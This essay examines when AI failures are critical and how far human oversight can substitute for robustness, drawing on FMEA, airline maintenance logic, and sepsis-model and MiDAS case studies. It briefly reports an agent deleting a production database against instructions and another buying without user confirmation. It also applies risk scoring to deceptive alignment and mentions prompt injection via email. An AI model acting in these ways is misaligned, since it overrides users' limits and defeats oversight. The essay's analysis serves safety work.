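# When AI Failures Become Critical, and How Far Human Oversight Can Replace Built-in Robustness

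## What do failure, robustness and human oversight mean for an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sort job applications, flag bleeding in brain scans and write software, and they sometimes make mistakes. Organisations still use them, often because a person checks the output before it takes effect or watches the system while it runs. Engineers and lawyers call this human oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk, and aviation and nuclear power relied on people to supervise automatic machinery long before that. Developers can also reduce harm by building systems that make fewer mistakes or cope better with the conditions that cause them. Human oversight can sometimes make up for a less reliable system, but in other cases the person notices too late, cannot undo what has happened, or misses the one case that mattered.

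These questions are more pressing for AI agents, which take actions through software tools, such as running commands or sending email, as well as producing text. An agent's wrong action may take effect before anyone checks it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does nothing until someone acts on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two such incidents. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

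Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customer email. The agent reads each message, looks up the order, checks the request against the refund policy and writes a reply. If the policy allows a refund, the agent also uses a payment tool to return the money to the customer's card.

### Fault, error and failure

Standard 24765, the software-engineering vocabulary published by ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017), distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. A fault is a defect in the system, such as an incorrect step or data definition in a program. An error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, a gap between a computed value and the correct one, or an erroneous state of the system. A failure is externally visible and occurs when the system stops performing a required function or does not perform it within specified limits.

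In the shop, an employee might copy the refund policy into the agent's instructions but forget the line that excludes sale items. This mistake is an error in the first sense, and it creates a fault in the instructions. The fault has no effect for weeks because nobody tries to return a sale item. Then a customer does, and the agent calculates a refund of €80 when the correct amount is zero, which is an error in the other two senses. The agent's failure occurs when it calls the payment tool for €80.

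Suppose a clerk now reviews the agent's requests before they reach the payment tool, and refuses the €80 refund. Whether this counts as a failure depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The shop as a whole has acted correctly, even though the agent's output broke the policy. To measure what the clerk contributes, we have to consider the agent separately and count the blocked refund as its failure, because the shop's results alone would hide the errors that the clerk catches.

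The clerk's refusal also does not add the missing line, so the next customer with a sale item will get the same wrong offer. According to *software failure* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, such a failure recurs until someone removes the fault behind it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, contrasts software with hardware, whose parts break at random and at rates that engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they follow from the design and end only when the design changes.

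The terms "fault" and "failure" fit AI systems less neatly. In the example of the missing line, someone can point to the fault. Most agents, however, run on a language model, a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it. Such a model may misjudge a request even when every line of its instructions is right, and it may handle the same message correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The defect then lies somewhere in what the model learned, and there may be no line to correct. A failure also presupposes a requirement. Khlaaf objects to the common habit in AI research of treating a system as safe once it does what its makers intend, because what they intend can itself be harmful. If the shop's policy unlawfully denies refunds for defective goods, an agent that applies the policy faithfully meets its specification while customers lose money. This counts as a failure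 only if the requirements include the law, as they arguably should.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

ISO/IEC/IEEE define reliability as a system's ability to perform required functions under stated conditions for a specified period. Robustness covers changed conditions and deliberate attacks. It is the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Rabanser and colleagues give examples of changed conditions that suit the refund agent: a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", a database returns its columns in a different order, or a tool times out. They don't measure robustness to deliberate attacks, but a customer who hides a command to the agent in an email also tests its robustness.

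The 2017 vocabulary has no entry for resilience. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024), the draft of a standard published in June 2026, defines it broadly as the ability to provide required capability in the face of adversity, whether by avoiding it, withstanding it or recovering from it. Robustness is then one of several means to resilience. A narrower sense is more useful for thinking about oversight. In this sense, resilience means that after a failure the damage stays small, and the system and the people around it recover. This is close to the short definition in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, which describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event.

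A system can be reliable, robust or resilient without being the other two. For example, an agent might handle 998 of every 1,000 refunds correctly for a year. Then the supplier of the order database switches from day-first to month-first dates. A purchase made on 4 March now appears as 03/04, the agent reads it as 3 April, and it starts paying claims that expired weeks ago. The agent was reliable but not robust to the format change, and the system around it was not resilient, because payments went out immediately, with no limit, and nobody checked the totals.

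A second agent gets one refund in ten wrong, both on ordinary days and when customers rephrase their requests, tools time out or somebody tries to trick it. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the success rate under changed conditions by the rate under normal ones, capping the result at 1. The second agent scores 0.9/0.9, or 1. If the date change lowers the first agent's success rate to 60 per cent, it scores 0.6/0.998, or about 0.6. The less reliable agent is then the more robust one, if robustness means maintaining a level of performance, as it does for NIST. A steadily mediocre agent rates less well under the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, which uses the words "function correctly". The second agent also has no resilience if its wrong payments can't be reversed.

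The third agent is worse than both. It errs one time in ten at best, and far more often when a request is worded unusually. But the shop caps each refund at €50, holds it for a day before paying it and keeps a record of it. Staff cancel most of the wrong refunds during the hold, and when the daily total looks odd they switch the agent off and answer the mail themselves. The resilience here comes more from the shop than from the model. ISO/IEC's draft lists "human-in-the-loop" among its techniques for resilience, alongside redundancy and safe states. Human checks let people contain an agent's failures without making the agent itself more robust, and the question is how far that containment can replace robustness.

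Usage varies, so a reader who sees "reliable" in a product description should ask what it covers. Rabanser and colleagues make robustness one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, predictability and bounded harm, and an ISO/IEC quality model also places it under reliability. Distinguishing robustness from reliability is useful when a person does the checking. A clerk can learn the habitual mistakes of an agent that errs at a steady rate, but gets no such practice before the date change, which comes after a year in which the clerk has seen almost nothing go wrong.

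### What counts as human oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when their professional judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This working definition grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

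Oversight must be deliberate, so people who merely happen to catch the agent's mistakes are not overseeing it. A customer who writes back to say that the refund was too high helps the shop, as does a warehouse worker who spots an odd return, but nobody gave either of them the task, the training or the authority to step in.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the one before. *Handover* means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In the simplest case, the refund agent cannot find an order and passes the message to a clerk, who needs to know enough about the case to continue. This depends on the agent detecting that it cannot handle a case. In *error detection*, the agent gives no such signal, so the clerk must find the wrong refund among those the agent presents as correct and decide whether to override it.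 *Synergy* means that the person and the system together do better than either alone, which requires the clerk to let the correct refunds through. A clerk who stops every wrong refund and a third of the correct ones protects the shop's money but denies refunds to customers with valid claims.

They also argue for at least three layers of oversight, which usually fall to different people:

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm. The clerk refuses the €80.
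- *Systemic oversight* looks at many outputs together and changes the system or the way people use it. An analyst notices that refunds on sale items have climbed, finds the missing line and restores it.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer sees that the policy on defective goods breaks consumer law and has it rewritten.

Only the analyst removes the fault. If a shop has a clerk but no analyst, the same wrong refund will keep coming up, and the clerk will have to notice it each time to block it.

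### In the loop, on the loop and over the loop

Most writing on oversight classifies it by where the person stands relative to a "loop" of machine decisions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead classifies it by the person's causal role. With a human in the loop, the process yields no effective output without that person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can stop or change it. When the shop's clerk goes to lunch, refunds that need approval wait until the clerk returns, but refunds that go out after ten minutes unless the clerk cancels them all get paid, including the one for the sale item. An older, influential scale of automation levels puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the second only gave the machine slightly more authority.

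*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds an "over the loop" role, in which people set objectives and review aggregate performance. This scales well, but people notice harm to individuals late.

| Position | What the person at the shop sees | When | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | One proposed refund, with as much of the case as the screen shows | Before payment, which waits | That refund |
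| On the loop | A running list of refunds, perhaps with alerts | While the agent works | Refunds that have not yet gone out, and whether the agent keeps running |
| Over the loop | Weekly totals, complaint rates, samples of past cases | After payment | The agent's instructions and limits; past refunds only if the shop can get the money back |

For Baum and Laux, the dividing line is whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, so elapsed time matters less. A clerk who reviews the day's refunds at night can still stop each one if the bank hasn't released them yet. But if the clerk reads the list an hour after the money has left, they can only try to recover the payment or change what the agent does tomorrow. People can also act beforehand, as with the €50 cap, a human decision that limits every later refund, including those nobody reviews.

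What the person sees matters as much as when they see it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail. A clerk may approve "refund the customer for the broken lamp" while the agent's call to the payment tool is for €890 instead of €89. The clerk can also miss errors by reading only the agent's own summary of the case. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgment by independent means. If the summary leaves out that the lamp was a sale item, the clerk cannot, and their judgment largely repeats the agent's.

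So a gate does not guarantee oversight. Many agents send approval prompts, which are requests for permission to take an action, but the person who answers them is often just the user who wanted the task done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this blurs the distinction between user and overseer. Baum and Laux go further and don't count someone as an overseer if that person has to click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgment. A person on the loop who has the preparation and the power to step in may protect customers better. Baum and Laux accept that one person can both run a process and oversee it, though running it is in tension with keeping a critical distance from it.

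Monitoring an agent's overall activity can reveal harm that approving each action separately would miss. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as producing streams of micro-actions, each with low stakes, whose combined effect can still be severe. For example, a reasonable clerk would approve each of four hundred €6 refunds to accounts that share one address. Only someone who looked at the refunds together would see the fraud, and by then most of the money would be gone. Checking every small step closely would use up the labour the agent was meant to save.

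Each arrangement therefore has to meet the same conditions, which Gaube and colleagues set out. To notice a failure, a person needs to have the relevant information, pick it out and read it correctly. To intervene, the person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that still works at that moment. How often all of this has to succeed depends on how much harm a single miss does. Human oversight can make up for what a system lacks only if a person can notice a given failure, act in time and correct it often enough, and any case for using a moderately reliable agent with a reviewer depends on this.

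## What makes a failure critical?

If a clerk gave every possible mistake by the refund agent the same attention, they would have no time for anything else. The shop therefore needs to know which failures are critical, meaning those it must prevent because it can't rely on correcting them later. Engineers usually start with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the procedure to a US military standard from 1949. Ford brought it into car making in the 1970s, and hospitals now use it too.

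### Failure mode and effects analysis

Analysts go through a system function by function and work out how each one could fail. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) divides the work into six steps, which might go like this for the refund agent:

1. *List the functions.* The agent reads a message, looks up the order, checks the policy, writes a reply and calls the payment tool.
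2. *List the failure modes*, which are the ways a function can go wrong. The agent may call the payment tool with the wrong amount, for the wrong card, or twice.
3. *Find the causes.* A double payment can happen when the tool times out and the agent repeats a call that had in fact gone through.
4. *Trace the effects*, first locally and then for the whole system. The ledger shows two payments, and the shop is €40 short.
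5. *Score the failure* for severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D), and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number.
6. *Propose actions.* The shop could number every refund, so that the payment tool rejects a repeat.

Each score runs from 1 to 10, so the risk priority number, S × O × D, lies between 1 and 1,000. A high detection score means that people would probably miss the failure. For severity, Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* assigns 2 and 3 to a slight annoyance, 7 and 8 to failures such as a product that doesn't work, and 9 and 10 to effects on safety. The double payment might get 3 for severity and 4 for occurrence. It might get only 2 for detection, because a bookkeeper compares payments with orders every evening. Its risk priority number would then be 24.

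Numbering the refunds lowers the occurrence score, and having a clerk review them lowers the detection score. Neither reduces the cost of a double payment once it has gone through. Barsalou points out that severity falls only if a new design prevents the failure from having that effect, as a €50 cap does for large refunds. In FMEA terms, a human check therefore improves only detection. Multiplying the scores is a problem with the method because it lets a low detection score offset any severity.

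### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Suppose the shop scores two more failures. In one, the agent emails the whole customer file, with addresses and payment details, to a stranger. This gets 10 for severity but only 2 each for occurrence and detection, because a filter on outgoing mail stops nearly all such messages. In the other, the agent greets customers by the wrong name, which gets 2 for severity and 5 each for occurrence and detection. The leak scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and the greeting 2 × 5 × 5 = 50, so a shop that fixes the highest-scoring failures first will fix the greeting before the leak.

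The scores are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. A severity score of 10 counts as five times a score of 2, as if one catastrophe were equivalent to five annoyances. The other two scales have a similar problem. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses scales for hospitals on which occurrence runs from below 0.01 per cent to above 5 per cent, a factor of at least 500. The chance that a failure goes unnoticed runs from below 1 in 10,000 to above 1 in 5, a factor of at least 2,000. Scores of 1 to 10 cover both ranges, so a doubled score can mean far more than a doubled risk.

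Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure scored 10, 8 and 3 for severity, occurrence and detection with one scored 3, 8 and 10. Multiplying the scores gives 240 for both, but the few defects that go undetected in the first case can kill a customer, while the many in the second only annoy customers. Car makers knew about this problem, and the industry's older rules required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score.

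In 2019 the US and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the product with a lookup table. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an FMEA standard for vehicles, adopted the same method. The table assigns each combination of scores an action priority of High, Medium or Low, giving the most weight to severity and the least to detection. For a High rating, the team must either improve something or write down why the present safeguards are enough. For Medium, it should do one or the other, and for Low, neither is required. In Barsalou's example, scores of 10, 6 and 2 and scores of 2, 6 and 10 both multiply to 120, but the table rates the first set High and the second Low.

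Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of scores to compare the two methods. The table rated 3,199 of them High, but 249 of these had a risk priority number below 100, so a team using the commonly recommended cut-off of 100 would not have acted on them. Another 625 combinations had a risk priority number of 100 or more, although the table rated them Low. The simulation used each score from 1 to 10 equally often, which wouldn't happen with real scores, so the counts show how the two methods differ but are a poor guide to any particular factory.

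Under the table, a catastrophe's rating still depends on someone's estimate of how well a check works. When severity is 9 or 10 and occurrence is 2 or 3, the priority is Low for detection scores up to 4, Medium for 5 and 6, and High for 7 and above. The leak of the customer file therefore rates Low, the same as the wrong greeting. It no longer ranks behind the greeting, but the shop doesn't have to act on it as long as it trusts its mail filter. If the shop scored the filter 7 instead of 2, the same leak would rate High.

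An occurrence score of 1 has an even larger effect, because every combination that contains it rates Low. Car makers can defend this, since a 1 may mean that the cause cannot arise, but it is much harder to defend for failures that nobody has been able to count. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies FMEA to deceptive alignment, in which training rewards an AI system for outputs that trick human reviewers and the system then pursues harmful goals. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. If these ratings are translated into scores of 10, 2 and 10, the risk priority number is 200 and the priority is High. With an occurrence score of 1, the number is 100 and the priority is Low. I would be surprised if any team could justify choosing between 1 and 2 here, but the choice determines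 whether anyone has to act.

### Two failures of a medical AI

Mercolli and colleagues, who work in nuclear medicine at Bern University Hospital, give illustrative scores for a simplified hospital process. A scanner produces an image, a machine-learning system processes it (for instance, by marking possible tumours), and physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment. The last column adds the action priority that the car industry's table would give. This is only a rough guide because hospitals and car makers define their scales differently.

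| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computer breaks down | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Low |
| The model is not robust and gives a faulty result | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 | Medium |
| The model gets unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 | Low |
| Miscommunication leads to the wrong treatment | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 | Low |

A breakdown delays treatment, but it is rare and everyone notices it. A model that lacks robustness may overlook a tumour because of small variations in the image, and the result looks like any other. That difference accounts for most of the gap between their scores of 5 and 240. The table also ranks miscommunication that injures a patient below unsuitable input, which has half the severity, a reversal like the one in the shop example.

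Mercolli and colleagues point out that the model's error leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also miss it, so a careful review justifies a lower detection score. Lowering that score from 10 to 2 would reduce the number from 240 to 48. They conclude that even an unreliable system can fit into a safe clinical process, but they advise against relying on the review alone, because it would then be the only step between the model's error and the patient. They also recommend regular in-house tests of the model.

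A reasonably good reviewer is also not enough to earn the lower score. The scale gives a detection score of 10 to every failure that goes unnoticed more than 20 per cent of the time. Physicians who caught three out of four of the model's errors would prevent a great deal of harm, but the score would still be 10 because they would miss 25 per cent.

### The decision logic of reliability-centred maintenance

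Airlines took a different approach, which puts the consequences of a failure before any score. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978) describes methods that United Airlines and others had developed since the 1960s. Airlines used to overhaul parts at fixed ages, until their data showed that many parts did not become more likely to fail with age. Sorting failures by consequence let them drop much of the overhaul work. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 scheduled overhauls for 339 items, while the programme for the later DC-10, which used a forerunner of the method, scheduled them for seven.

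For each way an item can fail, analysts answer up to three questions in order. Would the crew notice the failure during their normal duties? If so, could it directly endanger safety? If not, would it interrupt operations? The answers lead to one of four branches:

| Consequences | When maintenance is justified | If no preventive task is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden: the crew would not notice | Always | Inspect regularly for failures that have already happened; redesign may be desirable |
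| Safety | Always | Redesign is required |
| Operational: flights are delayed or cancelled | If it costs less than the failures it prevents | Accept the failures, or redesign if the losses are large |
| Repair costs only | If it costs less than the repairs it prevents | Accept the failures; redesign may be desirable |

On the safety branch, a task counts as effective only if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. If no single task does, analysts try a combination, and the airline may have to restrict the aircraft's use or ground it while engineers work on a new design. The failure rate doesn't affect the decision, because the aim is to prevent the very failures needed to calculate one. In FMEA, by contrast, a low occurrence score can move a fatal failure down the list.

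When nobody knows whether the crew would notice a failure or whether it would endanger safety, Nowlan and Heap advise analysts to generally assume that the crew would not notice it and that it would endanger safety. Analysts can relax these assumptions once the aircraft has produced data in service. This leads to some unnecessary maintenance at first, but analysts don't have to choose between a rating of 1 and a rating of 2 without evidence.

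The same logic applies to AI systems if we substitute human checks for maintenance. When a failure threatens safety and checking can't reduce the risk enough, someone has to change the system or stop using it for that task, even if checking is cheap or a redesign is expensive. Redesign can also move a failure to another branch. Nowlan and Heap note that redundancy, such as a second pump, can nearly always turn a safety problem into an economic one, and that instruments can make hidden failures visible.

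One part of Nowlan and Heap's logic does not carry over to AI systems. They hold that the crew will always notice a failure that directly affects safety, so a hidden failure can do no immediate harm and is dangerous because something else may fail later. The shop has failures of this kind. For example, if the €50 cap stops working and nobody notices, nothing happens until the agent tries to pay out €5,000. But a tumour that the model misses harms the patient directly, even though nobody in the hospital notices. For AI systems, analysts therefore have to ask about safety even when a failure would go unnoticed.

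### How severe is too severe?

Nowlan and Heap accept a critical failure in a transport aircraft only if it is extremely improbable. US and European certification guidance for large aeroplanes sets numerical limits. A catastrophic failure, which typically destroys the aircraft and kills most people on board, should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A hazardous failure, which may seriously injure or kill a few people, should happen less than about once in ten million hours, and a major failure, which noticeably reduces safety margins, less than about once in 100,000. In addition, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe.

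Test flights cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because that would take about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Nowlan and Heap put the whole test programme for a new airliner at 1,500 to 2,000 hours. Manufacturers instead base their case on the design. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. This reasoning does not hold if one cause can disable both. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that AI agents built on the same model often fail together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates the risk of them failing together. For example, a second agent that checks refunds with the same model as the first may misread the refund policy in the same way.

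#### Rare disasters and averages

Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They add that the severity of AI agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Average severity can therefore be misleading.

Suppose two refund agents each handle 100,000 requests a year. Agent A gets 1,000 of them wrong, at €20 each, which costs the shop €20,000. Agent B gets only 100 wrong, which costs €2,000, but it also has a 1 per cent chance each year of making a €1.8 million mistake. That risk adds an expected €18,000, so both agents cost an average of €20,000 a year, or 20 cents per request. In a two-year trial, however, B has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding the €1.8 million mistake, in which case it appears to cost a tenth as much as A. B is also more accurate, at 99.9 per cent against 99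 per cent. A large insurer might be indifferent between the two, but a small shop could absorb A's losses indefinitely and would go bankrupt the first time B made the €1.8 million mistake.

#### Small errors in large numbers

Harm can also build up without any disaster. Suppose one model answers ten million customer queries a day for thousands of shops, and one answer in 10,000 is wrong and costs somebody €5. On the hospital scale above, a frequency of 0.01 per cent lies at the border of "failure unlikely", and a €5 loss is at most a slight annoyance. Yet these 1,000 errors a day cost about €1.8 million a year, as much as agent B's disaster, and no single error is large enough for anyone to investigate.

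The total also depends on who bears the losses. If the errors are random, few customers will suffer more than one. But software failures are systematic, as Khlaaf pointed out, and a model that misreads messages in a regional dialect will turn away the same people at every shop that uses it. Analysts who score each error separately will miss this pattern, so they need to score it too, using the number of people affected as well as the error rate.

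#### Yardsticks for AI

General severity scales give no specific rating for deleting a database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale from 0 to 10 for the company's coding agent. A 10 is company-wide and irreversible harm, such as leaking a firm's entire source code. A 7 is harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Anthropic had a model grade sessions on this scale and on a second one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second scale is necessary because a user may want to delete the database.

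Anthropic's scale combines how bad the harm is with whether anyone can undo it. This helps rank sessions, but it can hide what a safeguard would change. For example, a backup from an hour ago makes a deleted table less serious but does nothing about a leak. The scale also suits coding agents better than medical ones, since the published examples involve code and data rather than injured people.

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA into AI-FMEA, which groups failures by where they occur: in a component such as the model, in the agent's working loop, in its conduct, or in the network of agents and people around it. It covers twelve failure modes and gives typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. For "unsafe actions", for example, the causes include excessive permissions, a mistaken target and having no way to roll back. Warning signs include attempted destructive commands, and controls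 include minimal permissions, an independent gate and human confirmation. The summary helps a team find failures it might have overlooked, but it contains no scores for deciding which to deal with first.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents to the authorities. A refund agent would not normally be high-risk, but the definition is still useful for judging how serious a failure is, because it covers violations of rights as well as physical damage. For example, a system that rejects job applicants because of their ethnic origin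 can cause a serious incident even if no one is injured and nothing is damaged.

The definition covers harm that has already happened and, except for infrastructure, leaves out whether the harm can be reversed. It also leaves out whether anyone would notice the harm, although an incident that nobody notices will never be reported. The shop needs more than this definition to decide in advance where a human check is enough.

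### Three questions for any failure

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, come close to what it needs. They hold that timely human intervention depends on the delay before an output takes effect, on how observable the system is, on how much attention people pay to it, and on whether they can correct a problem once they have found it. They also estimate the greatest damage the system could do, by imagining what a hostile person in control of it might achieve. We can condense these factors into three questions:

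1. *Would someone notice the failure in time?* In time means before it takes effect, or while people can still undo it.
2. *Can people undo the effects?* Williams and Yampolskiy also count switching the AI off, or handing over to a backup system, as correction. That prevents further harm but doesn't repair what has already happened, so here it is not enough.
3. *Is the harm tolerable if everyone misses it?* The answer should cover all the times the failure is likely to happen before somebody finds the cause.

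Correction works if someone stops the failure beforehand, or notices it afterwards and can undo it. The third question is about cases where correction fails. A failure is critical if missing it would be intolerable and the shop can't count on correction. When nobody knows the answer to a question, the shop should follow Nowlan and Heap's rule and assume the worse answer.

The third answer depends on which other safeguards we assume will hold. Williams and Yampolskiy illustrate this with a component that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant. If the component fails but a backup works, the plant loses a day's production. If the backup fails too, the plant may lose its core, and if the containment also fails, millions of people may be harmed. An analyst should state which of these cases they are assuming.

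Here is how four failures of the refund agent fare, assuming that a clerk sees each refund before payment and that the agent can send email by itself:

| Failure | Noticed in time? | Undoable? | Tolerable if missed? | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds €80 for a sale item | Usually, if the clerk sees the order and the policy | Before payment, yes; afterwards only with the help of the customer or the bank | Yes, unless it continues for months | No |
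| The agent refuses a valid claim | Rarely, because no payment reaches the clerk and many customers give up | Mostly, by paying late | Once, yes; as a pattern, no | As a pattern |
| The agent deletes the order database | Within minutes | Yes, with a recent backup that the agent can't reach | No | Only without such a backup |
| The agent emails the customer file to a stranger | Perhaps, but only after sending | No | No | Yes |

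This order differs from a ranking by severity. On Anthropic's scale, deleting the database would score about 7 and a refused claim little more than 1. With a good backup, though, the shop can recover from the deletion in an afternoon, while wrongful refusals can go on for a year. The leak is critical by any measure. It is safer to let the agent look up only one order at a time, so that it never has the whole file to send, than to have the clerk approve every outgoing attachment. If the clerk checked them all, a single mistake would still expose every customer.

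Some remedies improve one answer but worsen another. Holding refunds for three days instead of one gives staff more time to catch mistakes, but it makes every honest customer wait two days longer. A clerk who worries about wrong refunds may start rejecting doubtful claims. This replaces a failure that shows up in the accounts with one that doesn't, because a customer who was wrongly refused and stays silent looks like one who had no claim. An analyst could find such customers by rereading old messages, but the shop would have to keep those messages, and a leak would then expose more.

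## When do AI failures go undetected?

A clerk can refuse a wrong refund only after noticing that it is wrong. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists three chances to notice failures in advanced AI systems: audits before release, monitoring during use, and investigation after an incident. Gaube and colleagues add that successful oversight depends on how detectable an error is as well as on the overseer's ability to identify it. Training the clerk therefore helps with some failures, but not with those where the clerk has no right answer to compare the output with or never sees the cases that would reveal the fault.

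### Plausible output and no right answer at hand

Many reviewers see only the output, unlike the clerk who checks the €80 refund with the order and the policy on the screen. Pan and colleagues cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court, apparently produced by AI. An invented reference has authors, a year and a title like any other, so a reviewer has to look it up; reading more carefully doesn't help. Carelessness in human work often shows in the writing, but reviewers lose that cue with a language model, which produces false sentences as fluently as true ones.

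Failures can go undetected even when an AI system looks information up. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model then presents as current. The procedure is real, the technician follows it, and no single component appears to have failed.

They also count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it by invalid reasoning. Suppose the refund agent refuses a claim because it misread the date of purchase, but the item was bought on sale and couldn't be refunded anyway. The refusal is correct, so a clerk who checks only the outcome finds nothing wrong. The agent may later misread the date of a full-price purchase and refuse a refund the customer is owed.

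### The truth arrives late or never

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside a hospital's electronic patient records, estimates which patients are at risk. When a score appears, nobody yet knows whether it is right. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes the delay while staff take samples, process them in a laboratory and interpret the results. If a doctor waited for those results before judging the warning, it would no longer be useful.

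Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to tell whether the prediction was right. If a patient gets antibiotics after an alert and stays well, the outcome doesn't show whether the drugs prevented sepsis or the alert was false. A company that rejects a job applicant on a model's recommendation never learns how that person would have performed.

### The fault shows only in aggregate

Most sepsis patients do eventually get a diagnosis, so a hospital can compare the model's scores with what happened. Wong and colleagues did this in 2021 for the first version of the Epic model, by then in use at hundreds of US hospitals. *Physiological Data Integration* summarises their results:

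- The model flagged 33 per cent of the patients who had sepsis, so it missed two in three.
- Of the patients it flagged, 12 per cent had sepsis, or about one in eight.
- The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. According to the *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, later outside studies with 922,754 cases gave a pooled AUC of 0.65. Results varied enormously between hospitals, and chance explains almost none of the variation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. Epic's figure may well have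 been accurate for its three sites and still been a poor guide to performance at another hospital.

Doctors using the model could hardly have noticed this while treating patients. They knew it missed some patients, as every such model does, but to tell whether it missed a fifth or two thirds, someone would have had to count the alerts that should have come and didn't. The fault also has no clear beginning, because a model that suits a hospital's patients badly does so from the day the hospital switches it on. It lasts until someone measures it or replaces the model.

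Epic has since replaced the first version of its sepsis prediction model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version. That is a large improvement, but results still varied between institutions and most alerts were false. The paper also notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them on their own patients.

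Bias goes undetected in the same way. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 4 per cent of valid claims from most customers and 8 per cent from people who write in a regional dialect. Among 50 valid claims in dialect, it would wrongly refuse about four. An unbiased agent would wrongly refuse four or more about one time in seven, so a clerk checking those claims would have little reason to suspect bias. Among 1,000 such claims, the agent would wrongly refuse about 80 and an unbiased one about 40, a gap too large to put down to chance. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign group fairness and gradual loss of accuracy (drift) to people who watch results over days or weeks. The analyst can compare groups only if the shop records something that identifies them.

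### The people harmed cannot see or contest the decision

Customers often find mistakes that staff miss, provided they know that something has happened to them. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud in benefit claims, and until August 2015 the software decided cases without human intervention. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that a state review of some of them found 93 per cent to be wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specified that this error rate applied to cases the computer had decided. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

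Part of the cause was a fault in importing data. The system often accused people without having all the information it needed, according to records obtained by the Detroit Free Press and reported in Government Technology. Accused workers could usually have supplied the missing information, but Michigan's Auditor General found that many never received notice (Michigan Public, 2016). Those who did know about the accusation complained that appealing was a nightmare. The state still demanded $4,000 from one woman after she won her appeal.

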